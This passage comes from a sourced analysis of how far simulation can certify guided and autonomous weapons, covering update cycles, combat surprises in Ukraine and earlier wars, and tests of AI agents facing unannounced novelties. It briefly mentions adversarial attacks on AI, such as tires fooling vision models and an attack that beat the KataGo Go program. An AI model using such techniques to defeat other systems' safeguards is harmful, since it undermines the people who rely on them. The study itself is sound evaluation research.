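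Other parts of the cycle run at very different speeds. Tinker Air Force Base's *AWACS demonstrates historic firsts, receives and processes in-air EW updates in minutes* describes a trial in which a radar aircraft took in new data while flying. Building a detailed model of an enemy system can often take years, according to the *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) by the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon.

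| Task | Time | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a change, write a fix and deploy it | 3 hours | Goal; over half of more than 70 systems near or below it by June 2024, according to Koslov |
| Release an emergency change after validation of the need | 24 hours | Goal |
| Get an urgent change to flying units after validation | 72 hours | Goal, open to negotiation |
| Load a routine change on all affected aircraft of one fighter wing | 120 days | That wing's standard |
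| Send an update to an aircraft in flight | Minutes | Shown in a proof-of-concept test |
| Build a detailed model of an enemy system | Often years | Defense Science Board's assessment |

The 24-hour and 72-hour goals start only when somebody has validated the need for a change, so they leave out the time before anyone knew about the threat. An enemy can make that period last until the war begins by keeping a wartime reserve mode off the air. Exercises don't measure this period either, because the organizers supply the new signal. Koslov told reporters that even after detection, engineers and intelligence staff need some time to "crack the code" of a new threat.

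Unfamiliar equipment on the weapon's own side can also slow updates. According to the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing's *Dominate the spectrum*, the wing's team needed two weeks to understand the electronic warfare system on Ukraine's F-16s when preparing their mission data, then developed and tested the file in a partner country's laboratory. The squadron's director called the project's speed unheard of. Some older systems have decades-old electronics and one-of-a-kind software, which make a three-hour update much harder, as Breaking Defense points out. A missile sealed in a storage container is harder still to update, because someone has to open the container, connect the missile, load the software and check it. An army may have thousands of missiles in depots or aboard ships.

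### Drones in Ukraine

Small drones can have a much shorter cycle because their crews do part of the work themselves. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes MILELRS and MILBETA, Ukrainian adaptations of civilian software for radio control and flight. They show the crew when the enemy is jamming the link, and the crew can change frequencies by hand or let the software do it, during the flight and without a laboratory. But the software can only switch among frequencies that the drone's radio supports, and a different kind of attack, such as a false target, needs a different response.

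These crews learn about the jamming because they have a radio link to the drone. A fully autonomous drone may have no link, and if it doesn't come back, its owners may not know whether a jammer, a decoy, a gun or a software fault brought it down. Drones that survive bring back recordings of the countermeasures that failed, so engineers know least about the ones that work best. Observer drones, recorders that transmit a last message, and captured enemy equipment can help, but each adds cost or delay.

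RUSI's *In Ukraine war, a race to acquire smarter, deadlier drones* gives an average life of roughly a week for a Ukrainian drone at one stage of the war. Most such drones would be gone before a monthly update arrived, but their replacements can leave the workshop with the latest software. A cheap drone that armies use up quickly may therefore be easier to keep current than an expensive missile that spends ten years in storage.

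Some threats require changes to hardware. According to *Russian Drone Warfare* (2025), Russia was the first to use small attack drones guided through a fiber-optic cable. These drones have no radio link to jam, so updating a jammer's software won't make it work against them. Ukraine has also had to make physical changes to its long-range drones. The Kyiv Independent reports that one of their main protections against Russian air defenses is chaff, a cloud of tiny metal-coated fibers that confuses radar.

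Adversaries also keep introducing new countermeasures. On May 28, 2026, Ukraine's first deputy defense minister confirmed that Russia had begun fitting its Shahed attack drones with electronic warfare equipment to counter Ukraine's interceptor drones, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia upgrades Shahed drones with EW systems to jam Ukrainian defenses* (2026). A simulation used to certify an early interceptor could easily have treated the Shahed as a passive target.

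An army can also lose a service it doesn't control. On February 1, 2026, SpaceX blocked Russian forces in Ukraine from using its Starlink satellite network. Russia was looking for substitutes, including networks in which drones relay messages to one another, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026). Software can help a drone use another network only if one exists.

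### How fast coverage decays

A simple model shows how much frequent updates could achieve. All its numbers are illustrative. Suppose an update brings the threat models and the weapon fully up to date, and the enemy then adapts. After t weeks, the share of engagements with an unmodeled threat is

u(t) = 1 − exp(−t/12).

Coverage, the share of engagements with modeled threats, then shrinks by about 8 percent a week and halves in a little over eight weeks. If a new update restores full coverage every T weeks, the average unmodeled share is

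average u = 1 − (12/T) × (1 − exp(−T/12)).

With updates every 4 weeks, u is 1 − 3 × 0.283, or about 15 percent. With updates every 26 weeks, it is about 59 percent. For a weapon that beats modeled threats 95 percent of the time, the guaranteed average success rate p(1 − u) is about 81 percent with 4-week updates and 39 percent with 26-week updates. This supports the reply's point that update speed clearly matters.

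The model is generous to the reply, though. It assumes that each update covers everything the enemy is doing on the day it arrives. In practice, an update reflects the enemy as he was when engineers last had good data. Suppose the data are four weeks old when the update reaches the field. Or suppose each update arrives without delay but covers only half of the threats then missing. The average unmodeled share rises considerably:

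| Time between updates | Full and immediate coverage | Data four weeks old | Half of the missing threats covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 4% | 31% | 11% |
| 4 weeks | 15% | 39% | 34% |
| 12 weeks | 37% | 55% | 61% |
| 26 weeks | 59% | 71% | 78% |

Even daily updates based on four-week-old data would leave the average at about 28 percent. A program in this position gains little from updating more often until it can observe and understand threats sooner.

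The model also assumes that the enemy adapts at the same pace however quickly the other side responds, and that every weapon receives every update. It gives only averages, but the unmodeled share reaches 89 percent by the end of a 26-week interval, and an enemy who can guess the update schedule may delay an offensive until then.

The starting value is probably the most doubtful assumption. The model begins with u at zero, but in the first days of a war the enemy can switch on everything he has been hiding before the first update arrives. Russia lost nearly a dozen modern combat aircraft in the first two weeks of its 2022 invasion, according to Meduza's *How drones change everything and nothing* (2025). Air defenses were a known kind of threat, so this isn't an example of unmodeled threats, but it shows how much an air force can lose before a monthly update cycle delivers anything, and a short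 war may be fought entirely under the certificate issued in peacetime.

In other ways the model is too pessimistic about weapons that get few updates. Without updates, u approaches 100 percent, although real armies keep using old jammers and tactics for years. The model also leaves out how often a weapon beats a threat that its builders didn't model.

The results depend on how the update interval compares with the time constant, here 12 weeks. If the constant were a year, updates every 26 weeks would keep the average at about 21 percent. If it were two weeks, the average would be 57 percent even with updates every 4 weeks. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones "lost" due to EW increased to 45%* suggests that the constant can be short, since it reports that the increase happened within two months. Some of those losses may have come from wider use of familiar jamming, so the 45 percent figure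 isn't an estimate of u.

### Is simulation the fast part?

The Defense Science Board's study, published in August 2024, supports much of the reply. The board calls on the Pentagon to stop organizing testing around purchases and instead to develop systems, test them and assess adversary capabilities continuously. It found that the threats used to set a program's requirements often no longer match those that testers use years later. It recommends permanent threat assessment teams that work with the intelligence agencies, far more automated testing, and a central store for data that weapons collect in training and operations. If a threat developed beyond what a program had planned for, officials would have to formally accept the risk or plan an upgrade.

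The board also suggests a way to speed up the modeling. Analysts can often establish an enemy system's physical limits quickly, but they need longer to learn the details of its sensors and decision logic. A program could design its hardware around the physical limits from the start and leave the rest to later updates. This seems sensible, but the reply still faces a difficulty, because the details that take analysts longest to learn are among those the enemy can change fastest.

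The board concludes that digital tools are essential but "will not replace the need for live testing". They aren't always cheaper, either. The board found that a simulated assessment would have cost more than the live shock trials of the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford, which tested how the ship withstood nearby explosions.

Simulations run quickly, but it takes a long time to build one that officials can trust. Schmidt, Guertin and Robert (2026) report in *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* that the F-35's simulator became operational only after more than 1,000 of the aircraft had left the factory. A program can skip accreditation in an emergency, but it then relies on a simulation that nobody has properly checked.

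This matters most for the threat that prompted the update. After a few weeks of war, the model of a new jammer may be based on a handful of recordings and some guesses about its internal design. It will probably be the least validated model in the simulation, and the claim that the update defeats the jammer depends on it. Simulation provides better evidence that the update hasn't damaged the weapon's older abilities, since engineers can run the old and new versions against models they have had time to check.

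A commander may reasonably accept the new software anyway. If the jammer already defeats the weapon, an update that probably works is better than none. But an emergency repair requires weaker evidence than initial certification, and the prospect of later repairs gives officials little reason to believe that the original version will survive its first encounters.

### New faults and the staff to find them

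Schmidt and Nickolas Guertin both served as director of operational test and evaluation. The dilemma in their title is that the Pentagon can now field software faster than anyone can independently assess it. The Navy updated the Aegis combat system on its ships at sea in 2024, and other weapons can receive new code within hours or days. But each update can introduce bugs, and a fault in one system can spread to others that depend on its data.

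Frequent updates raise the risk of fielding a serious fault. Suppose each update has a 5 percent chance of containing one that the retest misses. With two updates a year, the chance of at least one such fault is about 10 percent. With 13 updates, one every four weeks, it is about 49 percent. If an autonomous fleet shares the same software, one bad update could disable the whole fleet. A fix may also make the weapon worse at other tasks, as nine rounds of repair made the Go program KataGo worse at ordinary Go.

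Schmidt and Guertin want automated tests to run after every code change, and limited "beta" releases that operators can quickly undo. Undoing an update helps only if the weapon is still within reach and someone notices the fault in time. Schmidt and Guertin also warn that the advanced test automation needed for this is still immature, and that small modeling errors can make results look better than they are. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*, Fenner says he is "not sold yet" on the commercial tools for speeding up his wing's work, though he calls many of them promising.

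Approval can take time as well. An update that responds to changed enemy countermeasures could easily count as a modification that needs a new senior review under the 2023 directive. If officials read the rule strictly, some urgent fixes will have to wait for the review or a waiver.

The Defense Science Board found a related problem in ordinary software programs. Developers of the Air Force's air operations center were producing new capabilities much faster than the schedule of formal test reviews allowed them to deliver. The board recommends separating safety-critical software from the rest, so that the less critical parts can change quickly while the safety-critical parts get more intensive testing.

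Reviewing all these retests takes people, and the Pentagon has cut the staff of DOT&E, the office responsible for independent oversight. In May 2025 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 service members, as Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) reported. He said a review had found redundant functions that slowed the delivery of weapons, and he expected to save $300 million a year. Before the order, the office had 126 authorized civilian positions, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). By January 2026 authorized civilian positions were back up to 45, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency.

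The office's oversight list fell from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programs had ended or merged, and the office decided that others no longer needed its oversight. In February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 programs on the Pentagon's "middle tier" route for rapid prototyping and fielding, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

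GAO found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes but left staff with more work than they could handle. Some were overseeing programs in fields they didn't know well, and Breaking Defense lists electronic warfare among the gaps in expertise. The order also ended the office's contract support. A letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), which opposes the cuts, quotes GAO's finding that staff then went about two months without access to the central store of test data. Congress has since required the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties, and DOT&E is analyzing its workload.

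DOT&E doesn't write mission data files or run the services' operational tests, so the cuts need not delay any updates. Former officials told Defense One that the office's second opinions might get worse but that safety might not suffer. Still, when updates rely on simulated retests, someone outside the program needs to check whether those retests were good enough, and the Pentagon now has fewer people to do that for a growing number of updates.

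## How often combat has produced threats that testers had not modeled

The limit on simulation credit hardly matters if a weapon meets an unmodeled threat in one engagement out of a hundred, but a simulated success rate is nearly useless as a forecast if the weapon meets one in half its engagements. Only combat can show how common these threats are, and combat reports rarely record what the testers knew beforehand.

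A surprise in combat is evidence of a limit on what simulation can certify only if testers could not have simulated the threat, because it was unknown, concealed or invented later. If testers knew of the threat but left it out, or tested the weapon against a weaker version than the enemy used, the remedy is better simulation.

### The Excalibur shell

The best-documented case involves Excalibur, an American 155 mm artillery shell that steers itself to coordinates entered before firing. It tracks its motion with inertial sensors and uses GPS to correct its estimated position. GPS signals are very weak when they reach a receiver, which makes them easy to jam or spoof.

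Patt (2024), in *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt*, told a House subcommittee that the shells hit their targets 70 percent of the time when first used in Ukraine and 6 percent of the time six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming. Patt, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, credited the figures to Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank. Watling and Sylvia (2025), in *Competitive Electronic Warfare in Modern Land Operations*, give the same two percentages, but they date the 6 percent to August 2023 and do not mention six weeks. They attribute most of the early misses to wrong coordinates from the soldiers calling for fire.

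Other accounts also point to a slower decline. A confidential Ukrainian military assessment covers nearly 3,000 shells fired between December 2022 and August 2023. Their hit rate fell from 55 percent in January to 6 percent in August, according to the Kyiv Post's summary of New York Times reporting. The Economist's *Electronic warfare* (2023) dates the start of the trouble to March 2023, after which weeks went by without a successful hit. A six-week collapse may well have occurred that spring, perhaps on one part of the front, but the whole decline seems to have taken at least seven months, and longer if the 70 percent figure refers to 2022.

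The low figure is shaky. The Washington Post obtained the assessment and reported, in an article reprinted in the Sun Journal, the analysts' caution that crews fired far fewer shells late in the period and that nobody observed where many of them landed. The Kyiv Post adds other possible causes, such as wrong target elevations and gun crews skipping time-consuming calculations, and notes that nobody has published what counted as a hit. Guided shells from other Western countries, including some that do not use GPS, also became less effective, for unclear reasons. Jamming still seems the best explanation for most of the fall, because bad coordinates were a problem from the beginning and would have had to become much worse to cut the hit rate by a factor of nine.

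Excalibur's testers had thought about jamming for years. DOT&E's fiscal 2008 entry on the shell, *Excalibur XM982 Precision Engagement Projectiles*, warned of "significant risk" that no version would meet its requirements under GPS jamming. The contractor redesigned the antennas and software, and the Army planned tests against accredited jamming threats. The fiscal 2009 entry describes 28 shells fired at ranges of 9 to 35 kilometers, 26 of them with jamming present. The average miss was under 10 meters, although only 21 of the shells worked properly. After the operational test of that version in 2010, DOT&E's *Excalibur* concluded that, with accurate target locations, the shell could meet its requirements against targets protected by countermeasures. According to DOT&E's *Excalibur Increment 1b M982E1*, which covers fiscal 2014, a later version achieved the required accuracy of 10 meters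 with or without jamming.

These results are hard to reconcile with 6 percent unless Russia's jamming differed from the testers' in strength, density or kind. The public reports do not describe the test jammers, so it is impossible to say which. The testers could plausibly have underestimated its strength, because Army Technology's *Land Electronic Warfare Evolution* reports that the electronic attack equipment pro-Russian separatists used in eastern Ukraine exceeded NATO's estimates. The tests and the war may also have involved different versions of the shell, since public accounts do not establish which one Ukraine received.

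Excalibur is a poor argument for replacing simulation credit with live testing, because the shells that did well under jamming were real shells fired on real ranges. If the jamming on those ranges was too weak, a simulation using the same threat estimate would also have made it too weak, but its users could have tried ten times as many jammers with some extra computing time.

### Other guided weapons in Ukraine

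The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one, lost accuracy faster but partly recovered. Ukraine began using it in February 2023, to Russia's surprise. According to the assessment obtained by the Washington Post, success rates dropped within weeks, and bombs missed by 65 feet to about three-quarters of a mile. The manufacturer supplied an improved version in May. Russia increased its jamming over the summer and the hit rate was lowest in July, but the rate was above 60 percent for much of the year, and Ukraine kept using the bombs.

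Noise jamming alone should not explain misses as large as three-quarters of a mile. A JDAM that loses GPS continues on its inertial sensors, and the US Air Force says that half of such bombs should still land within 30 meters of the target after a flight of up to 100 seconds, provided the aircraft gives them a good starting position. False GPS signals might explain the largest misses, and so might a poor handoff of data from the aircraft. The Kyiv Post notes that it isn't clear whether Ukraine's Soviet-designed fighters can pass encrypted GPS data to an American bomb. If the handoff was the cause, part of the surprise came from a combination of bomb and aircraft that American testers had little reason to try before the war.

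The launcher seems to have mattered for another bomb as well. Nearly 90 percent of the small GBU-39 bombs that Ukraine dropped from aircraft hit their targets, according to the assessment. Ukrainian officials called the Ground Launched Small Diameter Bomb (GLSDB), a version of the same bomb fired from the ground by a rocket, ineffective by comparison. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, said that a weapon which outside experts took to be the GLSDB had failed for several reasons, including jamming and logistics. In his account, troops try a weapon three times and then throw it aside. The Japan Times (2024), in its version of the New York Times story, instead reports that the weapon performed well at first and became less effective as Russia adapted. The newspaper had seen only one of the two Ukrainian reports behind the story.

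Claims about rockets from the HIMARS launcher vary even more. One senior Ukrainian official told the Washington Post that jamming had made HIMARS "completely ineffective" by the war's second year. According to the same article, Kyiv still considered the rockets effective, although jamming could make them miss by 50 feet or more. A miss of that size would spare a pontoon bridge but might still damage an ammunition depot. Counting every weapon that somebody has called ineffective would therefore overestimate the damage done by surprises.

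Some weapons kept working despite jamming. The British Storm Shadow cruise missile has two other navigation systems besides GPS, one of which compares the ground below with a stored map, and officials said that jamming affected it less. Russian air defenses shoot some of these missiles down, but that is a familiar threat. The American ATACMS missile was also still succeeding in the spring of 2024. Storm Shadow's record suggests that q, a weapon's success rate against unmodeled threats, depends partly on design. A jammer that defeats one kind of navigation leaves a different kind working, even if nobody simulated that jammer. Most of these successes were recent, though. Ukraine had received the GBU-39 only in November 2023, and Ukrainian officials expected the success rates of the weapons then working to fall sharply within a year.

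A senior American official said the Pentagon had anticipated that Russian electronic warfare would defeat some precision-guided munitions. The claim suits the Pentagon and the official provided no documents to support it, but it is consistent with Excalibur's test history. It implies that the United States supplied some of these weapons knowing they might be vulnerable. If so, the low hit rates are a poor measure of how much the threat surprised testers.

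### Drones

In April 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that most small drones from American start-ups had performed badly in Ukraine, that troops found them expensive and hard to repair, and that Russian jamming had caught the makers unprepared. Skydio, a California company, had designed its drone in 2019 to US military communications standards. Its chief executive, Adam Bry, conceded that the drone was not very successful at the front. The company then developed a new model based on Ukrainian experience. In November 2025 the Journal reported that Ukraine's security service had stopped using Anduril's Altius attack drone in 2024 because it crashed and missed its targets. Anduril replied that failures are a normal part of developing weapons.

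Jamming of radio links was already known in 2019, as Russian-backed forces had been jamming drones in eastern Ukraine since 2014. But standards written for peacetime flying and for wars against insurgents probably omitted it or gave it too little weight. Some of the Altius failures may also have come from faults unrelated to the enemy, and outsiders cannot tell how many.

A drone can also fail against threats that everyone expects. European Security & Defence's *The Search for Game-Changers in Ukraine* (2022) describes a sharp drop in reported strikes by Ukraine's Turkish-made TB2 drones in the fifth week of the war, most likely because air defenses and fighters had shot down most of them. The TB2 is slow and easy to see on radar, so any competent simulation would have predicted heavy losses once Russia had properly organized its air defenses. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach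 Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, drawing on RUSI's interviews with Ukrainian officers, reports that of the 100 to 150 long-range attack drones launched at a well-defended site, about 10 usually arrive. Ukraine launches that many because it expects the losses. A low hit rate, then, may only mean that p, the success rate against modeled threats, is low.

Fiber-optic drones are a better example of a threat that planners missed. Their operators control them through a cable instead of a radio link, so radio jammers can't break the connection and detectors that rely on a drone's radio signals can't find them. Russia brought them to the front in 2024, and within about a year both armies were using them in large numbers.

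Yet the idea was old. Armies have steered anti-tank missiles by wire since the 1950s, and the US Army was testing missiles guided by optical fiber in the 1980s. The new part was putting the cable on a drone cheap enough to use by the thousand. An engineer in 2021 could easily have described such a drone, and testers could have included one in a trial of a counter-drone jammer, but they had little reason to choose that idea over many others that seemed just as plausible and came to nothing.

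Jamming also encouraged both sides to add machine vision to their drones, usually in a limited form in which a pilot chooses a target and software keeps the drone pointed at it for the last stretch, where the radio link often fails. Under the Pentagon's definitions this is semi-autonomous. Most published countermeasures are traditional, such as smoke, nets, camouflage and dummy targets. Crews at Russian airfields did something more unusual in 2023, covering bombers' wings with car tires. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said the following year that tires on the wings make it difficult for many computer vision models to recognize an airplane. That is an American interpretation, and other observers thought the tires were meant to protect the aircraft from blast. When Ukrainian drones struck several bomber bases in June 2025, video showed tires on some of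 the aircraft they hit. Human pilots steered those drones, so the attack is little evidence of how well tires would work against software searching for targets on its own.

### Missiles and air defenses

One of the clearest cases of concealment is the SA-6, a mobile Soviet air defense missile that Egypt and Syria used in the 1973 Middle East war. Israel knew the missile existed because the Soviet Union had shown it in a Moscow parade in 1967. But Israeli aircraft carried warning receivers and jammers designed for older missiles, and this equipment could not handle the different kind of radar signal that guided the SA-6. Pilots who flew low to avoid the missiles came within range of radar-directed guns. Israel lost about 100 aircraft in under three weeks, many of them to the SA-6 and the guns. A simulation built that summer could have included the SA-6 but modeled its guidance signal incorrectly.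 In 1982, after having years to study the missile, Israel destroyed most of Syria's SA-6 batteries in Lebanon in a single day.

In 1991 Iraq unintentionally created a threat that the American Patriot system's testers had not expected. Iraqi engineers had lengthened Soviet Scud missiles to reach Israel and Saudi Arabia, and the modified missiles were so badly balanced that they often broke up as they came down. The warhead then fell in an irregular corkscrew among pieces of the missile's body, which acted much like decoys. The Army at first claimed that Patriot had succeeded in 80 percent of engagements in Saudi Arabia and 50 percent in Israel, but the GAO later found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9 percent. Iraq had fired these missiles at Tehran in 1988, so analysts had some chance to learn how they behaved. A search for clever enemy tactics would probably not have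 revealed this behavior, because it resulted from bad workmanship.

A separate problem, a small timing error in the Patriot battery's software, caused the deaths of 28 American soldiers at Dhahran on February 25, 1991. The error grew while the system stayed on. After about 100 hours, the battery was searching the wrong part of the sky for the incoming missile, and it never fired. This was a fault in the weapon, and a simulation that ran for long enough could have exposed it.

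Patriot now faces a deliberate version of the 1991 problem. In *Ukraine works with RTX, Lockheed to update Patriot air defences*, Roaten reports that Ukraine's defense attaché in Washington told Janes that Patriot had been intercepting fewer Russian missiles because Russia had changed their trajectories. The two manufacturers were working on an upgrade. RUSI's *Iskander* finds that interception of the Iskander ballistic missile has been falling since about 2024, when the rate for the year was 15 percent in areas defended by Patriot, though it advises care with such averages. The Iskander could always maneuver, so a good simulation would have included some maneuvering, but Russia apparently found better maneuvers after watching Patriot at work for a year. Patriot is also closer to an autonomous weapon than anything else in the Ukrainian record, because it can detect, track and engage missiles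 while its operators only supervise.

### Sorting the surprises

Some of these classifications are guesses, since they depend on tests and intelligence that remain secret.

| Case | What was known beforehand | Most likely cause of the surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Excalibur, 2023 | Jamming, which live tests included | Tested too gently |
| JDAM, 2023 | Jamming, but perhaps not its effect on bombs from Soviet-designed aircraft | Tested too gently, or left out |
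| Small American drones, from 2022 | Jamming of radio links | Left out, or tested too gently |
| Fiber-optic drones, 2024 | Cable guidance for missiles | Left out |
| Tires on bombers, 2023 | Camouflage in general | Left out, if they were meant to fool software |
| Patriot against the Iskander, from 2024 | A missile that could maneuver | Invented later |
| SA-6, 1973 | The missile, but too little about its signals | Concealed |
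| Modified Scuds, 1991 | The missile, but apparently not how it would break up | Unknown |

Only the last three cases clearly support a ceiling on what simulation can certify. The Ukrainian cases higher in the table mostly involve familiar countermeasures used in greater strength or in new combinations. For these, simulation is more a solution than a cause of the problem. A test team can simulate a guided shell against one jammer, then ten, then a hundred, and show officials the level of jamming at which it starts to miss. The team would not need to know how many jammers Russia has, but it would need laboratory tests with the real receiver to confirm that the model is accurate under strong jamming. A program that reports only the success rate at the expected level of jamming omits the level at which the shell starts to miss.

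There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this sorting. First, hindsight makes countermeasures look more foreseeable than they were. Almost everything an enemy does resembles something in an old manual, so an analyst who accepted loose resemblances could put every row of the table in the "left out" category. Second, a test program has to choose which threats to test in advance. If it has money for 20 threats and there are 500 plausible ones, most of those it leaves out will never matter, but it can't tell which. Some of the cases that better simulation seems able to prevent would therefore recur with any simulation the program could afford.

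The other reason is that a test may be too gentle because the testers didn't know how strong the threat was. They usually rely on intelligence estimates, which can miss jammers that the enemy hid or built after the test. For Excalibur, the case with the best numbers, the public record doesn't show whether testers knew about the stronger jamming and tested too gently anyway, or didn't know about it.

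### From hit rates to the unmodeled share

Those numbers give a rough lower bound on u. In the earlier formula, S = p(1 − u) + qu, q cannot be negative, so u must be at least 1 − S/p. If p is the 55 percent of January 2023 and S is the 6 percent of August, u is at least 1 − 0.06/0.55, or 89 percent. On this reading, roughly nine in ten shells by August were meeting conditions that the January shells had not.

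The result cannot serve as an estimate of the unmodeled share for certification, because it compares August with January, when some jamming was already going on, and uses no simulation results. It also assumes that jamming caused the whole fall, and it counts jamming stronger than the tested kind as an unmodeled threat. If only a new kind of threat counts, u could be close to zero, and the error would be an estimate of p that was much too high. Under either definition, an official who relied on the test results would have been badly wrong about the summer of 2023, but the remedy differs. The calculation does show that a countermeasure can affect most of a weapon's engagements for months, so assuming that u never exceeds a few percent is optimistic.

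The date of the fall affects whether updates could keep up with new threats. If success decays exponentially, the Ukrainian assessment's drop from 55 to 6 percent over about 30 weeks gives a time constant of 13.5 weeks, close to the 12 weeks assumed in the illustrative model of updates. Patt's version, which has less support, is a drop from 70 to 6 percent in six weeks, which gives about 2.4 weeks. With a full and immediate update every four weeks, the average unmodeled share would be about 13 percent under the Ukrainian assessment and 51 percent under Patt's version. Relying on updates would look nearly hopeless at Patt's rate, but could still be workable at the slower one.

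Patt also told Congress that a radio in Ukraine lasts about three months before it needs reprogramming or replacement, and that a new weapon is at its best for about two weeks before countermeasures emerge. Both figures are rules of thumb, again credited to Watling, and countermeasures take longer to become widespread than to emerge. The pace also varies by weapon. JDAM lost accuracy within weeks, whereas Patriot had been in Ukraine for about a year before its interception rate fell so far. Jamming may adapt even faster in the future, because Watling and Sylvia expect armies to replace specialized jammers with programmable radios and to use algorithms to generate signals tailored to particular targets.

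The way these cases became public limits how far they can be generalized. The Ukrainian officials who spoke to the Washington Post said they hoped to draw attention to their problems, while a weapon that keeps working for two years rarely makes the news. Armies also hide failures, which biases the record in the other direction, but a list of famous surprises still cannot show how many weapons encountered no unmodeled threats.

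Test results are just as hard to obtain. DOT&E's *Global Positioning System (GPS) Enterprise* says that the reports on the new military GPS receivers and control system will be classified. The secrecy is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from comparing the jamming in a test with the jamming in a war. The war in Ukraine may also not resemble the wars that other armies are preparing for. Its front has moved slowly, which gives both sides time to study each other. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, doubts that NATO forces should simply adopt the practices of Ukrainian units, and the same caution applies to the rates at which those units' weapons become less effective.

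Most of these weapons were also not autonomous. Excalibur and JDAM fly to coordinates chosen by a person, and their main weakness was a dependence on satellites that an autonomous weapon might not share. A weapon that finds its own targets is instead exposed to decoys and camouflage. The Army once planned a version of Excalibur that would search for vehicles and tell them apart. DOT&E noted in its 2008 entry that earlier shells of this type had succeeded against fully exposed targets but were "consistently not successful" against targets that used countermeasures. Testers had foreseen those countermeasures and found the weakness in testing rather than in combat. The entry gives no hit rates and the technology is now old, but the result is evidence against assuming that target-seeking weapons will face fewer surprises than GPS-guided ones.

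No public source gives a direct estimate of u for any weapon. An estimate would require a record of why each shot failed and a list of the threats included in the certifying simulation. Ukraine has part of the record and the Pentagon has the list, but if anyone has combined them, the result is not public.

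## How autonomous systems behave when a threat is new to them

A large unmodeled share does less harm if the weapon copes well with threats its builders left out. The Go program KataGo won only about 3 percent of its games against the first ring attack, but it couldn't raise an alarm, switch to a backup or return to base, as a weapon might. No trials of an autonomous weapon against hidden threats appear to be public. The nearest evidence comes from simulated tasks that outsiders changed without warning, and from attempts to fool image recognition with printed patterns.

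### Surprises chosen by another team

The most systematic experiments come from SAIL-ON, a research program on AI in unfamiliar conditions. When announcing the program, DARPA (2019) wrote that AI systems adapted poorly to changes that troops commonly face, including an adversary's surprise actions. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025) report in *Introduction to open-world AI* that the program ran until 2023, with ten teams designing software agents and six testing them. In earlier research, the people who designed an agent had often also chosen the surprises used to test it. SAIL-ON restricted communication between designers and testers, so its tests resembled blind trials.

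The program defined a novelty as a situation that violates an agent's implicit or explicit assumptions about the world, including other agents. The final list had eight types of novelty, from new objects to opponents with new goals, and testers usually graded novelties as easy, medium or hard. An unmodeled threat would count as a novelty, but so would many harmless changes.

*Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes one of the tests, which used Monopoly. An agent played a series of games, and partway through, the testers changed the rules or the board for the remaining games. They might add dice, or give one of the two most expensive properties its own color. A player normally has to own every property of a color before building on any of them, so the owner of the recolored property could build right away. The agent had to adapt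 within a few games, without retraining. The testers drew on 45 to 50 such changes and kept the program that generated them secret.

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports one agent's results from an independent evaluation. Each trial consisted of 100 games against three simple opponents. The agent won 76 percent of its games before any change. The table shows how often it won afterwards and, in parentheses, the share of trials in which it correctly detected the change.

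| What changed | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classes of objects or actions | 71% (40%) | 65% (47%) | 29% (48%) |
| Attributes, such as rents | 70% (90%) | 94% (90%) | 62% (75%) |
| Positions and color groups | 75% (52%) | 78% (32%) | 82% (32%) |

Most of these changes lowered the agent's win rate only slightly, and some raised it. The exception was the hardest group of new objects and actions, where the agent won 29 percent of games. Four equally good players would each win 25 percent, so the agent had lost nearly all of its advantage. A rival agent that was weaker at ordinary Monopoly won 43 percent under the same changes.

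The testers' grades predicted difficulty poorly, since the agent did better after "medium" changes to attributes than with no change. Holder and colleagues concluded that there is no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance. They also found that good performance after a change did not depend directly on detecting it, which fits the bottom row of the table. Some agents did well because their method of play never relied on what had changed. A weapon can be resilient in the same way. The Storm Shadow missile, for example, navigates by the ground below when it loses GPS.

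### The same method in a military simulator

Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023) adapted the program's list to air strikes in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*. In their basic scenario, software flies a fighter against an ammunition store guarded by two surface-to-air missile launchers. The surprises they propose include launchers that start to move, launchers that turn out to be decoys, and sensors that report false data. They also propose changes in missile range, graded easy, medium and hard for average ranges of 50, 55 and 60 kilometers. An agent that treats the range as fixed does not detect the change and keeps sending aircraft that get shot down.

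Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues ran experiments of this kind in *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World*. Simulated F-35s had to destroy a radar station without being hit by a missile battery. A baseline agent planned every mission from the same model of the enemy. An adaptive agent, HYDRA, compared the result of each battle with its prediction. If the two differed too much, it tried changes to its model until the prediction matched the result. Each campaign had 20 battles, and the surprise began in a randomly chosen battle.

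Before the surprise, the baseline destroyed every target and lost no aircraft. These are the results afterwards in the more realistic of two simulators:

| Surprise | Targets destroyed, baseline | Targets destroyed, HYDRA | Aircraft surviving, baseline | Aircraft surviving, HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer enemy missile range | 0% | 9% | 0% | 64% |
| Harder target | 0% | 64% | 100% | 93% |
| Severe weather | 0% | 71% | 100% | 100% |

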